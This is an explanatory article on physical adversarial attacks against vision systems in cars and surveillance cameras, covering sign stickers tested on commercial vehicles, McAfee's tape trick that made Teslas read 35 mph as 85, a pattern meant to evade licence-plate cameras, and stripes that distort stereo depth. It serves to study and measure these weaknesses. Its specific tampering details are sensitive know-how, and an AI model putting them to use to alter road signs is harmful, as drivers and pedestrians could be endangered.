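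Wu and colleagues then trained networks on a different attack, which slides a grey rectangle across the picture to find where it raises the loss most, then runs PGD on the pixels inside the rectangle. The resulting network labelled over 90% of the stop signs correctly under strong sticker attacks and made no errors on the unaltered ones. The face-recognition network trained this way also withstood patches that covered 20% of the picture.

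This fits the REAP results, in which detectors trained on patches withstood small patches well. But in both experiments, the test attack resembled the training attack because each changed only part of the picture. Neither shows how a network trained this way would handle a poster over the whole sign, projected light or a sticker on the camera lens.

### Four cars on a car park roof

Wang and colleagues tested the attacks on four borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They presented their peer-reviewed study at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2025. To protect the manufacturers, they name five models (the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson) but don't say which four they tested. Cars 1 and 2 recognised stop signs, and cars 2, 3 and 4 recognised speed limits, so there were five functions to attack.

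Wang's team chose three sign-hiding attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: the 2018 stickers by Eykholt's group, a 2019 attack by Zhao and colleagues, and the 2022 attack from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. Nobody had released the code, so the team rebuilt all three with advice from the original researchers. Two of the rebuilt versions came within about 3 percentage points of their published success rates, and the third exceeded its published rate.

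Outsiders can't inspect a car's software, so the team computed the stickers on two surrogate models, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. Three attacks, two surrogates and five functions made 30 combinations. They drove past each sign three times at 5 miles per hour, on the roof of a multi-storey car park on sunny afternoons. They counted an attack as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

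The cars recognised the unaltered signs every time. Two of the 30 combinations worked in all three runs and the other 28 never worked, for an overall success rate of 6.67%. Both successful combinations were against car 2's stop-sign function, and none worked against its speed-limit function or the other three cars.

The published transfer rates were no guide to which attacks would work:

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked |
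|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's group, 2018 | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| Zhao and colleagues, 2019 | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The 2022 attack had fooled one unnamed commercial car in its original paper, so success on a single car reveals little about others.

Three runs are too few to rule out an attack that works occasionally. An attack that works half the time has a 12.5% probability of failing three times in a row, so some of the 28 failures may be attacks that sometimes work. Each car already took over two hours to test, and the light would have changed during a longer test. Wang and colleagues also estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts all sales of the five brands, although the team tested only one model each from four of them, so "at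 least" is not justified.

### What the cars remembered

To find out why the attacks did so badly, the team parked each car and showed it an ordinary sign for one or three seconds. They then hid the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and drove past where it had stood. Cars 2, 3 and 4 still responded to the missing sign in every trial. Object-tracking software typically keeps an object in memory for no more than about three seconds, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position. Wang and colleagues call this spatial memorisation.

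Storing a detected sign suits the purpose of the display, because a new speed limit applies only once the car has passed the sign, and a stop sign still applies if a lorry blocks the view for a moment. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could store it, while one who wants to fake a sign has to succeed only once.

Memory can't fully explain the results. Car 1 resisted every attack even though it never stored a sign in memory during these trials. Two attacks hid stop signs from car 2 in every run, despite its memory for them. The perturbations may not have transferred to most of the cars' detectors. Wang and colleagues call memory only one potential major factor, and they can't explain why car 2's stop-sign function was so easy to fool.

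### Corrected success rates

The usual success rate is an average over frames, so it conceals where along the road an attack fails. Wang and colleagues propose two replacements. Let d be the distance from which the model normally detects the sign, and divide it into n stretches with success rates f₁ to fₙ. Let v be the car's speed and t the shortest time it needs to store a sign. The car covers vt metres in that time, so it has d/(vt) chances to store the sign. The corrected rates are

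hiding: Πᵢ fᵢ^(d/(nvt))

faking: 1 − Πᵢ (1 − fᵢ)^(d/(nvt))

If d is 30 metres, v is 10 metres per second, t is one second, and an attack works 90%, 80% and 50% of the time in three stretches, the exponent is 1. The ordinary average is 73%, but hiding must work in every stretch, so it succeeds in 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36% of approaches. Faking must work in at least one, so it succeeds in 1 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 99%. When both have the same success rate in each stretch, faking is never harder than hiding, because success in every stretch also counts as a successful fake. With five chances and a 50% rate at each, hiding works 3% of the time and faking 97%.

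Wang and colleagues printed the three hiding attacks and tested them outdoors against the detectors that the original researchers had targeted with full knowledge of the weights. The table rounds the success rate for each stretch of road to a whole number.

| Attack | 0–5 m | 5–10 m | 10–15 m | 15–20 m | 20–25 m | 25–30 m | Average | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt's group | 42% | 10% | 24% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 56.8% | 6.6% |
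| Zhao and colleagues | 85% | 57% | 82% | 99% | 100% | 100% | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* | 89% | 57% | 14% | 3% | 48% | 75% | 47.5% | 5.2% |

The stickers by Eykholt's group worked almost perfectly beyond 20 metres, but the detector usually found the sign between 5 and 10 metres. In a car with this kind of memory, that detection would defeat the attack. On six other detectors that the attackers had not used, the three attacks had an average success rate of 39.1% before the correction and 12.6% after it.

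For fakes, the correction has the opposite effect and raises the success rate. By the ordinary measure, the hiding attack by Zhao and colleagues succeeded about three times as often as their fake stop sign on a known detector. After correction, the fake succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%. On unfamiliar detectors, the corrected rates were 64.2% and 12.4%. The correction can also make a design feature look unnecessary. Zhao and colleagues nested one pattern inside another so that a fake sign would work both near and far. This raised the average success rate from below 70% to above 80%, but the corrected rate only from 98.2% to 100%.

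The corrected rates depend on the assumed speed of the car and the time it needs to store a sign. Wang and colleagues averaged the rates over speeds of 25 to 35 miles per hour and storage times of 0.05 to 1 second. They used a range of storage times because they knew only that one second was enough. By their formula, the stickers from Eykholt's group would hide a stop sign in about 20% of approaches at 35 miles per hour if the car needs a full second to store it, and almost never if it needs 0.05 seconds. The formula also treats the stretches of road as independent. A sticker that works well in one stretch under a given light probably works better than usual in the next, so the corrected hiding rates may be too low.

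The slow drives on the roof also made hiding attacks harder, because they gave the car more time to detect the sign. If a car can detect a sign from 50 metres, it has about 22 seconds at 5 miles per hour but only 3.2 seconds at 35. With a storage time of one second and a success rate of 90% at each chance, the attack would hide the sign in about 9% of slow approaches and 71% of fast ones. The four cars might therefore have done worse at normal speed. The team tested only hiding attacks on these cars, so the conclusion that fakes are easier rests on the formula and on research models.

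### Tape on a speed sign and stickers on the road

Two well-known tests on Teslas came from security companies rather than peer-reviewed studies. In February 2020, McAfee published the results of 18 months of work on a Mobileye camera system then used in more than 40 million vehicles. McAfee's researchers first computed stickers that fooled their own classifier through a webcam. When they put such stickers on a 35 mph sign, two 2016 Teslas, a Model S and a Model X, read it as 85 mph.

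The researchers then removed stickers one by one to see when the error would stop. It persisted, and a single strip of black tape about two inches long, which lengthened the middle bar of the 3, was enough to cause it. With cruise control on, one of the cars accelerated towards 85 mph until the driver braked.

Fortune (2020) reports that the altered sign affected the car's speed only when the researchers repeated a certain sequence of switching on the driver-assistance function and encountering the sign. A 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's newer camera was not fooled, although McAfee calls that test very limited. McAfee describes the work as "highly academic at this time", and its researcher Povolny told Fortune that it was "quite improbable that we'll ever see this in the wild" before truly autonomous vehicles arrive.

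The other test concerned lane markings. News Sniffer's *Hackers trick Tesla into breaking speed limit by 50mph* mentions hackers who put stickers on the road surface to make Teslas veer into the oncoming lane, which matches a 2019 demonstration by Tencent's Keen Security Lab. This error is potentially more dangerous than a wrong number on a display because it changes where the car goes. Demonstrations like this show that such errors are possible, but they don't measure how often they would happen.

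Mobileye responded to the speed-sign test by saying that autonomous vehicles will not rely on cameras alone and will also use maps. A map could expose an impossible speed limit. However, when Wang and colleagues checked the websites and manuals of 13 car brands that offer sign recognition, they found no evidence that 12 of them used anything but the camera. The memory of past readings that they discovered may not help either. If an alteration changes the number on a sign instead of hiding it, the outcome depends on whether a later reading replaces the stored one, a question they left for future work.

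### A patterned Toyota and a surveillance camera

In August 2026, cybersecurity professional Bill Swearingen showed a car covered in a computer-generated pattern at the Def Con conference in Las Vegas. According to TechSpot's *A cybersecurity researcher covered a Toyota in an AI-generated pattern* (2026), he and the media company Donut Media had the car, a 2009 Toyota Yaris, driven past a licence plate camera made by Flock. The pattern is meant to stop the software from flagging the car as a vehicle, although the car stays visible in the recording.

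Swearingen searched for patterns by trial and error, using a model that generated a pattern and adjusted it if detection software still recognised the object underneath. He says he has run about 31 million tests and found patterns that defeat all 11 open-source detection algorithms he tried. He links some of these algorithms to commercial surveillance products.

He said of the Flock test, "We proved it was effective." The claim comes from the pattern's maker and doesn't include a success rate, and Donut Media had not yet released its video at the time of the report. One drive past one camera also can't show how the pattern performs in other light or from other angles. Even if the software misses the car, a system might be able to read the number plate separately and still track the driver.

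### Stripes that change the distance

A result from September 2026 involves no wrong label at all. Many vehicles, drones and robots judge distance with two cameras side by side. A nearby object appears in a different place in the two pictures, and the size of the shift gives its distance:

Z = F·B / s

Here Z is the distance, F the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the cameras and s the shift in pixels. With F = 1,000, B = 0.12 metres and a shift of 10 pixels, the object is 12 metres away. To find the shift, the software must match each point in one picture with the same point in the other. On a striped surface, every stripe looks like its neighbour, so if the stripes repeat every 5 pixels, the software may calculate a shift of 15 pixels and a distance of 8 metres, or a shift of 5 pixels and a distance of 24 metres.

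The University of Florida release *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes experiments by Sara Rampazzi's team and two Japanese universities. They projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then underestimated the distance to part of that vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The team found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models, and tested the team's defences in simulation and on a real vehicle at the university's test site.

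The team will present the study at the security conference ACM CCS in November 2026. The release includes no figure for how often the pattern caused braking. Rampazzi points out that fences and other regular structures can produce the same error, so manufacturers have a reason to fix it even if nobody exploits it. Her team's remedy is to make the software recognise repeated patterns instead of training it on more examples of them.

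### Have real attackers used these methods?

In the position paper *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), a group of academics and practitioners, doubt that research on adversarial examples reflects what attackers do. They argue that abundant evidence shows real attackers getting past machine learning systems with simple tactics, and that security teams have therefore given defences against adversarial examples little priority. They want researchers to describe attackers precisely and account for what each attack would cost.

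The evidence in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* comes largely from outside computer vision. The material published with it includes 100 phishing web pages that evaded detection and data from a 2021 contest in fooling phishing detectors. Later papers apply the argument to software that detects intruders in computer networks. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) says the earlier work failed to identify any real attacker who computes gradients. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds practical reasons: an attacker can't see the gradients of a deployed detector, and the detector isn't built to answer outsiders' queries.

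Access is less of a problem with cars. Anyone can buy or rent one and show it signs for hours, as Wang's team did, and McAfee's researchers borrowed Teslas from colleagues. A surveillance camera is harder to test because the person in front of it usually can't see the software's output. Swearingen practised on open-source detectors instead.

Academics, a security company's staff and a privacy campaigner carried out these product tests, and none of their accounts describes a crime or an accident that someone caused with an adversarial object. Someone may still have tried without being noticed, because when a pattern hides a person from a detector, the system raises no alert for the operator to investigate.

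Concern about deployed systems is based more on their growing use than on past attacks. At least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States offer camera-based sign recognition, according to Wang and colleagues. TechSpot reports that police forces, companies and local governments use automated detection to search more footage than people could watch. Fortune noted that in 2020 an attentive driver was still supposed to catch a misread sign. If software acts on a camera's output without a human check, the same mistake can have consequences before anyone notices. Surveillance also gives ordinary people a motive to evade detection. Swearingen says he wants to let them "opt out of being tracked."

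Even if the sceptics are right that real attackers don't compute gradients, they may be wrong about the risk. McAfee's researchers used computed stickers to find a weakness, but then needed only a strip of tape to exploit it. An attacker who copied the tape would be using a simple tactic, and a search for attackers who compute gradients would miss them.
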